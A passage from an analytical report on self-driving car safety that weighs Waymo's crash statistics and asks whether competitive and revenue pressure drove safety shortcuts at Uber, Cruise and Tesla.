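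Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other kinds of evidence, and that some uncertainty will remain whatever they do. The obvious alternative is to count injuries instead of deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so a company whose cars had injured no one could show after about 4 million miles that its injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. But fewer injuries need not mean fewer deaths, because a car could avoid thousands of small collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people.

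### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo has driven almost exactly RAND's minimum distance. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reported their release in September and noted that Waymo had for the first time converted its statistics into a number of crashes avoided. The table gives the main results, which include crashes regardless of fault. The intervals are calculated from the counts and treat the human rates as exact.

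| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

Waymo's cars do best at junctions, with 15 injury crashes between vehicles where human drivers would have had about 404. They improve least on human drivers in rear-end collisions, with 88 where human drivers would have had 169. The Waymo car was probably the one in front in many of these. Teoh and colleagues found 15 two-car rear-end crashes in Waymo's earlier record, and the other driver had run into the Waymo car in 13 of them.

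The figures for human drivers come from police records and traffic estimates for the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because about 32 percent of injury crashes never reach the police. That correction helps Waymo slightly, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. The figure for serious injuries is less certain. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and sets the crash aside as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Two more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95 to 91 percent.

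Waymo's staff do this analysis. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in a scientific journal, describes their method, and anyone can download the data. The crash data come from reports that Waymo must by law send to NHTSA, but only Waymo supplies the mileage.

The IIHS study is the best outside check. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, scrapes too minor to count as crashes, and cases where a person was driving, which left 736 crashes across all companies. They then judged from each account whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met or might have met this standard in about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human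 drivers in the same areas, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash rates 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was tiny. Only three crashes involved cyclists, too few to support a conclusion.

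Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's baseline, but only 1.49 in the IIHS study. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy districts, where people crash more, while the IIHS researchers averaged over whole urban areas. Waymo's latest rate of 0.67 is 82 percent below its own baseline and 55 percent below the IIHS figure.

Both studies rely on Waymo's mileage figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need them because it looks only at the mix of crash types. Its results are broadly consistent with Waymo's, but they cannot show how often the cars crash.

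Some of the reduction in injuries is not due to good driving. In 31 of the 64 crashes the Waymo car was empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo has a good reply, which is that airbags open in empty cars too, and crashes that set off airbags have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so beating it does not mean a robotaxi is as safe as a careful driver.

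There is not yet enough data to conclude much about deaths. Waymo groups them with serious injuries and says it has not driven far enough to report them separately. The IIHS study found no deaths in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers on comparable roads were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so over the same distance they would have had about one, with a one-in-three chance of none.

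At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Cars half as deadly would have about three, but ordinary drivers would also have three or fewer by luck about one time in seven. Waymo has also recreated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. That is encouraging, but simulating crashes caused by human mistakes cannot reveal new kinds of crashes that only a robotaxi would have.

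The case for rapid deployment is therefore strong for Waymo's existing service on the city streets where it has driven most. It is weaker on freeways, which both studies exclude and where the construction-zone failures that led to Waymo's June recall occurred. Waymo's safety record cannot justify a quick launch by Tesla, Zoox or the others, because their software and in some cases their sensors are different. Those companies also do not publish enough mileage for anyone to calculate their own safety records.

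## Did pressure to catch up cause Uber's testing shortcuts?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car travelling at 39 miles an hour hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Uber was behind its competitors at the time. In the previous six months it had cut the crew of each test car from two to one, and its engineers had decided to leave emergency braking largely to the remaining operator. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts such behaviour from a company trying to catch up. But Uber gave other reasons for both decisions, and bad management could also account for much of what went wrong.

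### The Tempe operation

The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest account of the crash. Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had more than 1,000 employees by then. In Tempe it kept 40 Volvo SUVs and employed 254 safety drivers and 16 supervisors. Much of the work was repetitive. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile loop where Herzberg died about 50,000 times, and the safety driver in the crash had driven it 73 times.

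When the operator in the fatal crash joined Uber in 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, and the other logged anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. It told investigators that this let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made logging simple enough for one person. Some employees objected on safety grounds, according to New York Times reporting cited in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018).

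The driver was streaming a television show on her phone, and she had spent about a third of the car's moving time looking down towards it. She had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes, so the crash was not caused by the need to look away from the road to use it, which was one objection to having drivers work alone. Losing a colleague probably mattered more than the extra work, since few people would watch television through a whole shift with a co-worker beside them.

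The NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report* describes how little supervision the driver in the Tempe crash had. Uber's self-driving unit had a technical team for system safety, but no formal safety plan, no separate division for operational safety and no safety manager. The head of operations filled that role without any experience of safety management. Uber banned phone use at the wheel and had a camera pointing at each driver, but managers seldom looked at the recordings unless somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. Uber's policy called for dismissal, but nine of the 18 only had to take more training. NTSB investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked the Tempe driver's recordings.

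### Why the car did not stop

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop. But the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. It also discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's label, so each time it relabelled her, it treated her as an object that had just appeared. And it could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who wasn't near a crosswalk. The data Uber gave the investigators show the result.

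| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
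| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane; the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The safety driver takes the wheel |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains the last 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it waited one second before responding, which Uber called "action suppression", while it checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path. The delay also gave the safety driver a chance to take over. If the danger remained, the car braked as hard as those two limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent the crash. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the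 crash less severe.

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres a second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. To stop in that distance it needed to brake at

v² / 2d = 19.3² / (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 m/s².

The Volvo's brakes could manage about 9 m/s² on that road, but Uber's limit was 7.

Removing the one-second delay would not have helped much on its own. Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s³, so the brakes needed more than a second to reach full permitted strength, which was nearly all the time left before impact. By a rough calculation, a car that began braking at once under Uber's limits would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 miles an hour. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20 miles an hour, a speed at which most pedestrians survive.

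Uber said it suppressed braking because its unfinished software raised false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for no reason is dangerous. The concern was reasonable. Uber's cars had 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not report how many of those 25 followed sudden braking.

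The risk of false alarms justifies the one-second check better than it justifies the rule that applied afterward. A danger that is still there a second later is less likely to be a false alarm, and braking hard at that point would at least reduce the injury. The investigators concluded that withholding hard braking when a crash was unavoidable made testing more dangerous.

Volvo had also fitted the car with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British organisation, Thatcham Research, repeated the crash on a test track with a dummy and also found that the standard car either avoided it or slowed down a lot.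 Uber and Volvo said the system was switched off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and because the brakes could not prioritise commands from two systems.

### The chief executive's ride

None of these explanations involves a deadline. The evidence for a deadline comes mostly from Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees of the unit in 2018 and saw internal emails and meeting notes.

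Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in the summer of 2017. The self-driving unit cost at least $600 million a year and was far behind its competitors, and news reports suggested that he should close it. According to the employees, the unit's head, Eric Meyhofer, and his senior managers feared he would. They planned to take him on a demonstration ride in about April 2018, which staff called "Dara's ride", and to hold a big public demonstration at the end of the year. Uber also hoped to open a self-driving service in Arizona by December, according to the New York Times report that Morris relayed.

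In November 2017 the product team sent out a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at the year-end demonstration. This appalled some of those working on safety, since engineers can make a ride smoother by having the car react to fewer of the things it detects. Two days later, several engineers emailed colleagues that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard by itself. They restored some of the swerving a few weeks later, but not the hard braking.

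The engineers gave safety as their reason, writing that emergency manoeuvres carried "real-world risk" if the safety driver was slow to take over and other drivers were not paying attention. Uber later told the NTSB essentially the same thing. One employee told Business Insider that gentler reactions might also produce a smoother ride.

The email is much weaker evidence than it first appears. The passage Business Insider quotes does not mention the ride or the new goal, so the connection rests on the two-day gap and one unnamed employee's remark. The November change also may not be the rule that was in force in Tempe. The NTSB report gives no date for that rule, and the car it describes could still brake fairly hard, at up to 7 m/s², if that would prevent a crash.

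Several employees also blamed bonuses that rewarded some staff for reaching milestones quickly, whether or not they had tested carefully. Uber replied that only a few people had received milestone bonuses and that it had ended them. It also admitted in its safety report that some of its measures of progress, which included miles driven without human help, had created "perverse incentives". Uber had given the safety driver in the crash an award for the last quarter of 2017, but it was for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

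Managers had some warning. A couple of days before the crash, a lead safety driver emailed Meyhofer a long list of complaints about how Uber ran the safety-driver programme. Drivers objected to long hours and unclear instructions, and most of all to working alone. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that Robbie Miller, an operations manager, wrote to executives five days before the crash that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that Uber had not properly vetted or trained some of its drivers. It is unclear whether this was the same email that Meyhofer received.

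Miller's figure implies about 14 damaged cars in one month, while the NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents in a year and a half, perhaps because it included only those in self-driving mode. Miller's warnings came after Uber had dropped the second driver, so they can't explain that decision. At least in the passages Corbett quotes, Miller complained about training and discipline, which are management problems.

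### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks poorly, supervising safety drivers ineffectively, and doing too little about "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg, who had taken drugs, crossed the road outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona, which had welcomed self-driving tests, did too little to oversee them.

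Green criticises this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*. He argues that anyone would have stopped paying attention after 72 uneventful trips round the same loop, so it makes no sense to treat the driver as the main cause and Uber as a mere contributor. This is a good point, because the NTSB's own report says that humans are very poor at monitoring automation. But the driver put on a television show despite knowing the rule against it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

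The NTSB never mentions pressure from rivals, a deadline or the demonstration ride. This is only weak evidence against the theory, since the report discusses few motives for Uber's decisions beyond those Uber gave. In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, said he thought Uber had dropped the second person because "everything was going so well" and the logging had become easier. If he is right, managers were complacent, as the driver was. That is hard to reconcile with the employees' account that everybody knew the software struggled to recognise pedestrians and predict their paths.

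### How much pressure explains

Uber's own explanation for cutting the crew is the best-documented link between growth and a safety shortcut. Uber told federal investigators that it wanted to run more test cars, and with one person per car instead of two, the same staff could run twice as many. The NTSB's account does not show that Uber wanted more cars because Waymo was ahead, although the employees' description of the unit makes this likely. The goal of a smoother ride cannot have been the reason for the cut, because the product team set that goal in November, after Uber had already reduced the crew.

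For the braking decision, the goal and the email are both documented, but the claim that the goal led to the email is only an inference. Uber's stated reason is credible, and the engineers had written it down four months before the fatal crash. No evidence links the planned ride to switching off Volvo's braking. But Uber and Volvo solved both technical problems within nine months of the crash, so Uber could have waited for a solution before testing at 45 miles an hour.

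Much of the rest looks like plain neglect. Uber's policy required drug tests, but the company never tested the driver in the crash, even afterwards. Managers could have watched a sample of the recordings each week without delaying a demonstration. Even a company in a hurry has little reason to skip checks that take so little time and effort. An engineer who had worked closely with Meyhofer told Business Insider that the real problem was poor communication, and that one team would not know when another had disabled a feature.

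This is probably the best alternative explanation. One group decided that a single person could run the car, and another decided that the car should leave emergencies to that person. Each had a defensible reason, but nobody had the job of noticing that only a bored employee, alone at night, could now brake in an emergency. Pressure is more dangerous in a company like this because no one is responsible for refusing. But it did not force Uber to take these shortcuts. Cruise was also trying to catch up with Waymo, and it used two safety drivers (Fortune, 2019).

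The employees' account is also only partly about competition. They say Meyhofer's team feared that Uber's chief executive might close the unit, and rivals mattered because their lead gave him a reason to do so. This is closer to Koopman's account of companies hurrying to satisfy their funders than to the race model. On the available evidence, pressure to catch up probably contributed to the removal of the second driver and may have influenced the braking decision, while bad management explains most of the failure to supervise the remaining driver.

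### Testing resumes

Uber stopped all testing on public roads after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there eight days later. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. When it resumed testing on 20 December 2018, its cars drove only a one-mile loop near its headquarters in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour and without passengers.

Uber again put two people in the front of each car. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds. Nobody could spend more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on after moving its own radar to a different frequency. Uber's software no longer waited a second before braking in an emergency, and it now braked hard even if that could only reduce the force of a crash. It also kept an object's past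 positions when it reclassified the object, and allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with a September 2018 version of the software, the software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the car would have hit her and stopped the car in time.

Uber also set up a separate safety department under a manager with long experience in the field, and let any employee ask for testing to stop. The pressure for results continued. In September 2018, according to Business Insider, Meyhofer's senior managers heard that "We need to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019". Uber restored the safeguards anyway, so a deadline did not rule them out, at least for a small test at low speed. Uber expected to need until 2024 to finish its new safety management system, but it sold the unit before then.

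## Did General Motors' revenue goals drive Cruise's expansion?

General Motors announced its growth targets for Cruise to investors, whereas Uber never published the deadline that its employees described. The targets' effect on safety is harder to establish than their existence, because Cruise was also racing Waymo, and Cruise's founder had his own reasons to hurry.

### What the targets required

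On 6 October 2021, GM (2021) told investors that it would double its annual revenue by 2030, from an average of about $140 billion, and that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by then. Just Auto reported that Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, still stood by the $50 billion figure in November 2023, when Cruise's cars were off the road.

Cruise also had a revenue target of $1 billion for 2025. In August 2023 GM's finance chief, Paul Jacobson, told an investor conference that Cruise had "not backed off" from it and that it was "time to start putting up the numbers", according to EV inFocus. He added that Cruise had largely solved its technical problems. Someone who worked at Cruise told Fortune that the company's internal goal was to reach $150 million in annual revenue by the end of 2023 (Mathews, 2024).

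GM's announcement did not give the fares or fleet size behind the $50 billion. The table assumes a $20 fare and 25 rides per car per day, every day of the year.

| | Rides a week | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise in July 2023 (actual) | 10,000 | 390 |
| $150 million a year | 144,000 | 820 |
| $1 billion a year | 960,000 | 5,500 |
| $50 billion a year | 48 million | 275,000 |

Twenty-five rides a day is a generous assumption. Cruise's cars were giving fewer than four each, partly because some ran for only part of the day. Even at 25 rides a day, earning $50 billion would have required more than 60 times as many cars as Waymo had in October 2026. A person familiar with Cruise's plans told Bloomberg that the company hoped to have 60,000 Origins, electric shuttles with no steering wheel or pedals, in 2026. At the same rate, they would have earned about $11 billion.

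The 2030 target was too far off to determine what Cruise did in any particular month of 2023, but the nearer targets left almost no room for delay. Rides were growing by 49 percent a month. After six more months at that rate, Cruise would have reached about 109,000 rides a week, still short of the 144,000 it needed to bring in $150 million a year. Cruise could not stop its cars for even a few weeks without giving up on that goal.

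### Why GM dismissed Dan Ammann

Dan Ammann, a former president of GM who had run Cruise since 2019, presented the $50 billion plan to investors and said that profit margins could reach 40 percent. Ten weeks later, on 16 December 2021, Barra dismissed him.

Bloomberg published an account of the dispute that month, citing people familiar with it. Barra and GM's board wanted Cruise's technology in Cadillacs and delivery vans as well as taxis, while Ammann wanted to start with the taxi business. He also wanted to list Cruise on the stock market fairly soon so that it could offer shares to engineers, who were scarce, but Barra wanted to keep Cruise inside GM. Ammann stood to receive stock worth about $25.6 million if Cruise went public or GM sold it. The two also disagreed over whether Ammann needed GM's approval to prepare to expand to more cities. Barra told Cruise's board on 2 November that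 there would be no listing soon, but Ammann kept arguing for one.

This account does not mention safety. Two years later, Bloomberg's *Mary Barra's $280 Billion Goal Confronts a Litany of GM Hurdles* described Ammann as the more cautious chief executive because he had postponed Cruise's original plan to open a service by the end of 2019. By then, some Cruise staff were sharing a picture of a T-shirt that read "Dan Was Right". But this was after the San Francisco crash, which would have made any previous chief executive look wiser in hindsight.

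In its statement *Leadership Changes at Cruise* (2021), GM promised to "accelerate the strategy" it had shown to investors. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, took over after first refusing the job. Vogt's predecessor, whom Barra had removed, had once delayed a launch, but he shared her revenue goal, and there is no evidence that she removed him for being slow.

### The expansion

Warnings about Cruise's readiness began before it charged for a driverless ride. In May 2022, someone who claimed to work at Cruise wrote to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides. The writer described cars that stalled, sometimes in groups, and blocked traffic until staff towed them away. The writer added that employees generally did not think Cruise was ready to launch, but that there was "fear of admitting this because of expectations from leadership and investors" (Stumpf, 2022, *Tipster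 Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems*).

Nobody has confirmed who wrote the letter. InsideEVs reported that Cruise responded by citing a survey of about 2,000 employees, 94 percent of whom agreed that safety was a top priority. The survey is a weak reply to the letter's claim that employees were afraid to speak. The commission gave Cruise its permit about two weeks after receiving the letter.

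In June 2022, a speeding Toyota Prius hit a Cruise car. That same month, about a dozen Cruise cars stopped in one intersection and blocked it for hours. GM executives, including general counsel Craig Glidden, asked whether Cruise's processes were robust enough, and some people at Cruise discussed running fewer cars in parts of San Francisco. Vogt dismissed these concerns, according to people interviewed for *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024). That summer, he announced that Cruise would enter Phoenix and Austin.

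The most direct evidence of a safety shortcut comes from the "Launch Readiness Reviews" that Cruise held whenever it wanted to add cars, hours or territory. About a dozen measures had to be "green" before it could go ahead. Two people familiar with the reviews told Bloomberg that Vogt began softening the measures. For example, Cruise cars occasionally drove through caution tape around construction sites, and Vogt decided this was tolerable if rare. Bloomberg connects the change to Vogt's aim of winning customers in big cities before Waymo did, but does not quote him giving that reason. He did not respond to its requests for comment.

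Cruise had 70 robotaxis in San Francisco at the end of 2022, when it applied to expand its paid driverless service (Cruise, 2022). By July 2023 it had 390 across its cities. On GM's earnings call on 25 July, Vogt called 2023 "our first year of rapid scaling" and promised several times as many cars within six months, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *General Motors Q2 2023 Earnings Results & Report* (2023). He expected to open in two or three more cities within 12 weeks. He also said that over their first million miles, Cruise's cars had 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers.

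Growth was expensive for Cruise, which lost $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, up from $1.36 billion in the same period of 2022, according to Fortune (2023). It lost $728 million in the third quarter, after averaging about $590 million in the first two. At the end of September it had enough cash for another nine months.

In August the commission voted to let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. City officials had complained for months that the cars blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews, and the fire chief said it was not her job to "babysit" the cars (Hetzner 2023, *GM's moonshot bet on self-driving cars sours*). A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring the car's passenger. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the cars, told Cruise to halve its fleet (Koopman 2024, *Lessons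 from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*).

The public learned of some internal warnings only in November 2023, when The Intercept reported on Cruise documents (summarised in SFist, 2023). Staff had been worried about how the cars behaved near children. In one test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still hit it with its side mirror at 28 miles an hour. Staff also knew that the cars could not detect holes in the road. Cruise denied that its cars failed to detect children or to be careful around them. The documents do not show recklessness by themselves, because any developer ought to keep a list of faults like these, but Cruise was adding cars quickly while some of them were unsolved.

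### The crash of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m., a woman was in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco, crossing against the light, when the driver of a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries, and Cruise later paid her between $8 million and $12 million.

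Cruise wrote in a blog post that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent, an engineering firm that studied the technical causes for Cruise, came to a different conclusion about the first impact, as Koopman (2024) shows in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The woman entered the robotaxi's lane about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of it, when it was travelling at 18.4 miles an hour, or 8.2 metres a second. To stop in that distance it had to brake at

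v² / 2d = 8.2² / (2 × 6.6) ≈ 5.1 m/s²,

or somewhat harder once the delay in the brakes is included. Ordinary brakes can do that, and Exponent found that braking at that moment would have avoided her completely. The car instead sped up slightly, and its software did not order it to brake for another half second.

The software had been tracking the pedestrian for more than half a minute. About five seconds before the robotaxi hit her, it had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that the two might collide. After the Nissan hit her, the software lost track of her, recognised her intermittently, and then braked for an unidentified object.

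The car's software then misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a minor collision, and it began to do so a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote staff in Arizona could assess the scene. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The car might have gone on for 100 feet, but it stopped sooner because one of its wheels spun against her legs, which the software treated as a fault in the car.

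Koopman thinks the car should have needed permission from remote staff before moving again. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, which Koopman takes to mean that the design was inadequate. Hurried testing can leave a design inadequate, but so can a failure to anticipate the situation. Exponent did not examine Cruise's safety engineering practices, so its findings don't show which was the cause.

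### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise filed the resulting report with the utilities commission in January (Cruise, 2024).

Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the morning of 3 October. That day Cruise met NHTSA, the DMV and the mayor's office, and in each meeting it tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging. The picture froze or went blank because the employee playing it had a poor internet connection at home. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, because they planned to let the video "speak for itself" and to answer questions. After the DMV meeting, one employee remarked that "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask", according to detailed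 notes on the report by Luu, a blogger.

Cruise was inconsistent about disclosing what happened. It sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, and city police, fire and transport officials saw all of it clearly and discussed it. But Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, although these reports are supposed to include details of what happened after a crash, and added it to the third at GM's urging. Its press staff also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, when senior members of the team knew this was false.

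On 24 October, Barra told analysts that Cruise had "tremendous opportunity to grow and expand". Hours later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit, accusing the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise then stopped its cars across the country, and Vogt resigned in November.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise's leaders had focused on correcting early news reports that blamed their car for the first impact. The law firm found no proof that they intended to deceive regulators, and called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound".

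The report also says that at 12:40 pm on 3 October, the safety and engineering teams asked senior managers whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix to help the cars detect people underneath them or beyond the area immediately around them. Vogt and Gil West, the chief operating officer, said the data did not justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

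It was reasonable to mention the overall record. Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million miles, and Waymo's later figures for human drivers imply a crash causing serious injury or death roughly every 4.7 million. But his staff had asked about a particular fault, which other cars in the fleet probably shared, and a short pause would have protected people while engineers worked on it. One former employee told Mathews that in 2022 Cruise would run fewer cars or stop the fleet entirely over small problems. If so, Cruise had become less cautious as it grew.

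Quinn Emanuel expressly excluded the safety of Cruise's cars and operations from its review, saying that engineers were better placed to judge it. Its report therefore cannot settle whether revenue targets led to safety shortcuts. GM and Cruise were joint clients of the firm. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported none of GM's. One would look in GM's discussions for evidence that Barra or her colleagues pushed Cruise to expand.

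### Revenue, Waymo or conviction

Inexperience with regulators explains Cruise's conduct after the crash much better than its expansion. Luu thinks the behaviour that Quinn Emanuel condemned is normal in technology companies and probably more open than most. Cruise's managers brought those habits into a business where a regulator could shut the company down. But two people told Welch that Vogt also told staff Cruise had to stand up to regulators as Elon Musk does, so part of the hostility was deliberate.

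Vogt also seems to have believed that his cars would save lives. He built his first self-driving prototype at 13, and a former employee recalled that he talked about deaths from drunk driving at almost every company meeting. Anyone who believes that delay causes deaths, and that the cars are already safer than human drivers, will easily tolerate a car occasionally driving through caution tape. Vogt might therefore have expanded quickly even without a revenue target. But his belief does not explain why Cruise had to reach new cities before Waymo, since Waymo's cars would have saved lives there too.

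The case that revenue goals drove Cruise's expansion rests on timing and employees' recollections. Cruise's fleet grew more than fivefold in the year when, by one account, its revenue target was $150 million, and one person recalled a constant feeling that "GM expects us to produce". Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor quoted in *On GM & Cruise*, thinks GM's projections probably assumed that Cruise would expand at full speed. Cruise could hardly have met those projections by expanding cautiously.

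But GM's general counsel questioned Cruise's processes in 2022, and GM generally left daily decisions to Vogt, even though its executives held four of the seven seats on Cruise's board. GM may have set targets that required haste and then failed to check how Cruise was meeting them.

Of the possible reasons for Cruise's expansion, rivalry with Waymo has the strongest evidence. People present at management meetings told Welch that Vogt was determined to win customers across the country before Waymo, as Uber had done against Lyft. Cruise had charged for driverless rides in San Francisco before Waymo, yet an employee remembered the feeling inside the company as "Waymo is better than us". In the race model, risk is highest when a lead is narrow and uncertain. But Waymo faced the same rivalry and expanded more slowly, so competition did not force Cruise to soften its reviews.

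On this evidence, the revenue targets probably encouraged Cruise's fast growth. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the race with Waymo better explains the weaker launch reviews. Neither the targets nor the race has a documented connection to the faults that Exponent found. The growth still mattered, because the more miles Cruise drove, the sooner one of its cars was likely to meet a situation its engineers had not planned for. Cruise had passed 3 million miles by July 2023 and 5 million by October.

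### GM gives up

In December 2023, Cruise cut 900 jobs, dismissed nine senior people and dropped its plan to operate in a dozen cities. GM cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion. Cruise's new chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, could veto any step of the relaunch. In May 2024, Cruise announced that it would resume self-driving tests in Phoenix with safety drivers aboard.

GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending about $10 billion on it. Barra told analysts that running and expanding a robotaxi service would take "quite a bit of capital" and was not GM's core business. Axios' *Why GM scrapped its $50 billion robotaxi dream* also cites higher interest rates, weak sales in China and the cost of electric cars. Safety failures contributed heavily to the outcome, since they led to Cruise losing its permit and stalled it for months while Waymo expanded. But Cruise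 had lost more than $8 billion between 2017 and September 2023, before the crash, and GM might eventually have abandoned it anyway.

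## Do laggards take more risks than leaders? Tesla and Waymo in 2025 and 2026

Cruise was close behind Waymo in 2023, but Tesla was years behind when it began carrying robotaxi passengers in June 2025. In the race model, a laggard can overtake a leader only by taking less care, so the model predicts that Tesla would accept more risk than Waymo. It also predicts that Waymo would become less careful as Tesla gained on it.

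### Tesla removes its safety monitors

Tesla started in Austin with about a dozen Model Y cars, each with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Within days, NHTSA was asking about rides in which the cars seemed to break traffic laws, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025).

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in September 2025 that there should be no monitors by the end of the year. In October he told investors that he expected large parts of Austin to be free of them by then, and in December he said that removing them would take about three more weeks. He also wanted 500 robotaxis in Austin and more than 1,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of 2025, but later cut the Austin goal to about 60, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running*.

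Tesla began removing monitors on 22 January 2026, three weeks after Musk's deadline, and did so in very few cars. About a year after the launch, Electrek counted 31 active Tesla robotaxis, 14 of them without a monitor. Texas had authorised 42 Tesla cars and 577 Waymo cars for driverless operation.

The fleet grew quickly from late summer. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin cars appeared to be running without monitors by 20 August. On 3 September Tesla held an event in Austin for the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, and announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 1 million driverless miles, up from 380,000 in late July, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026).

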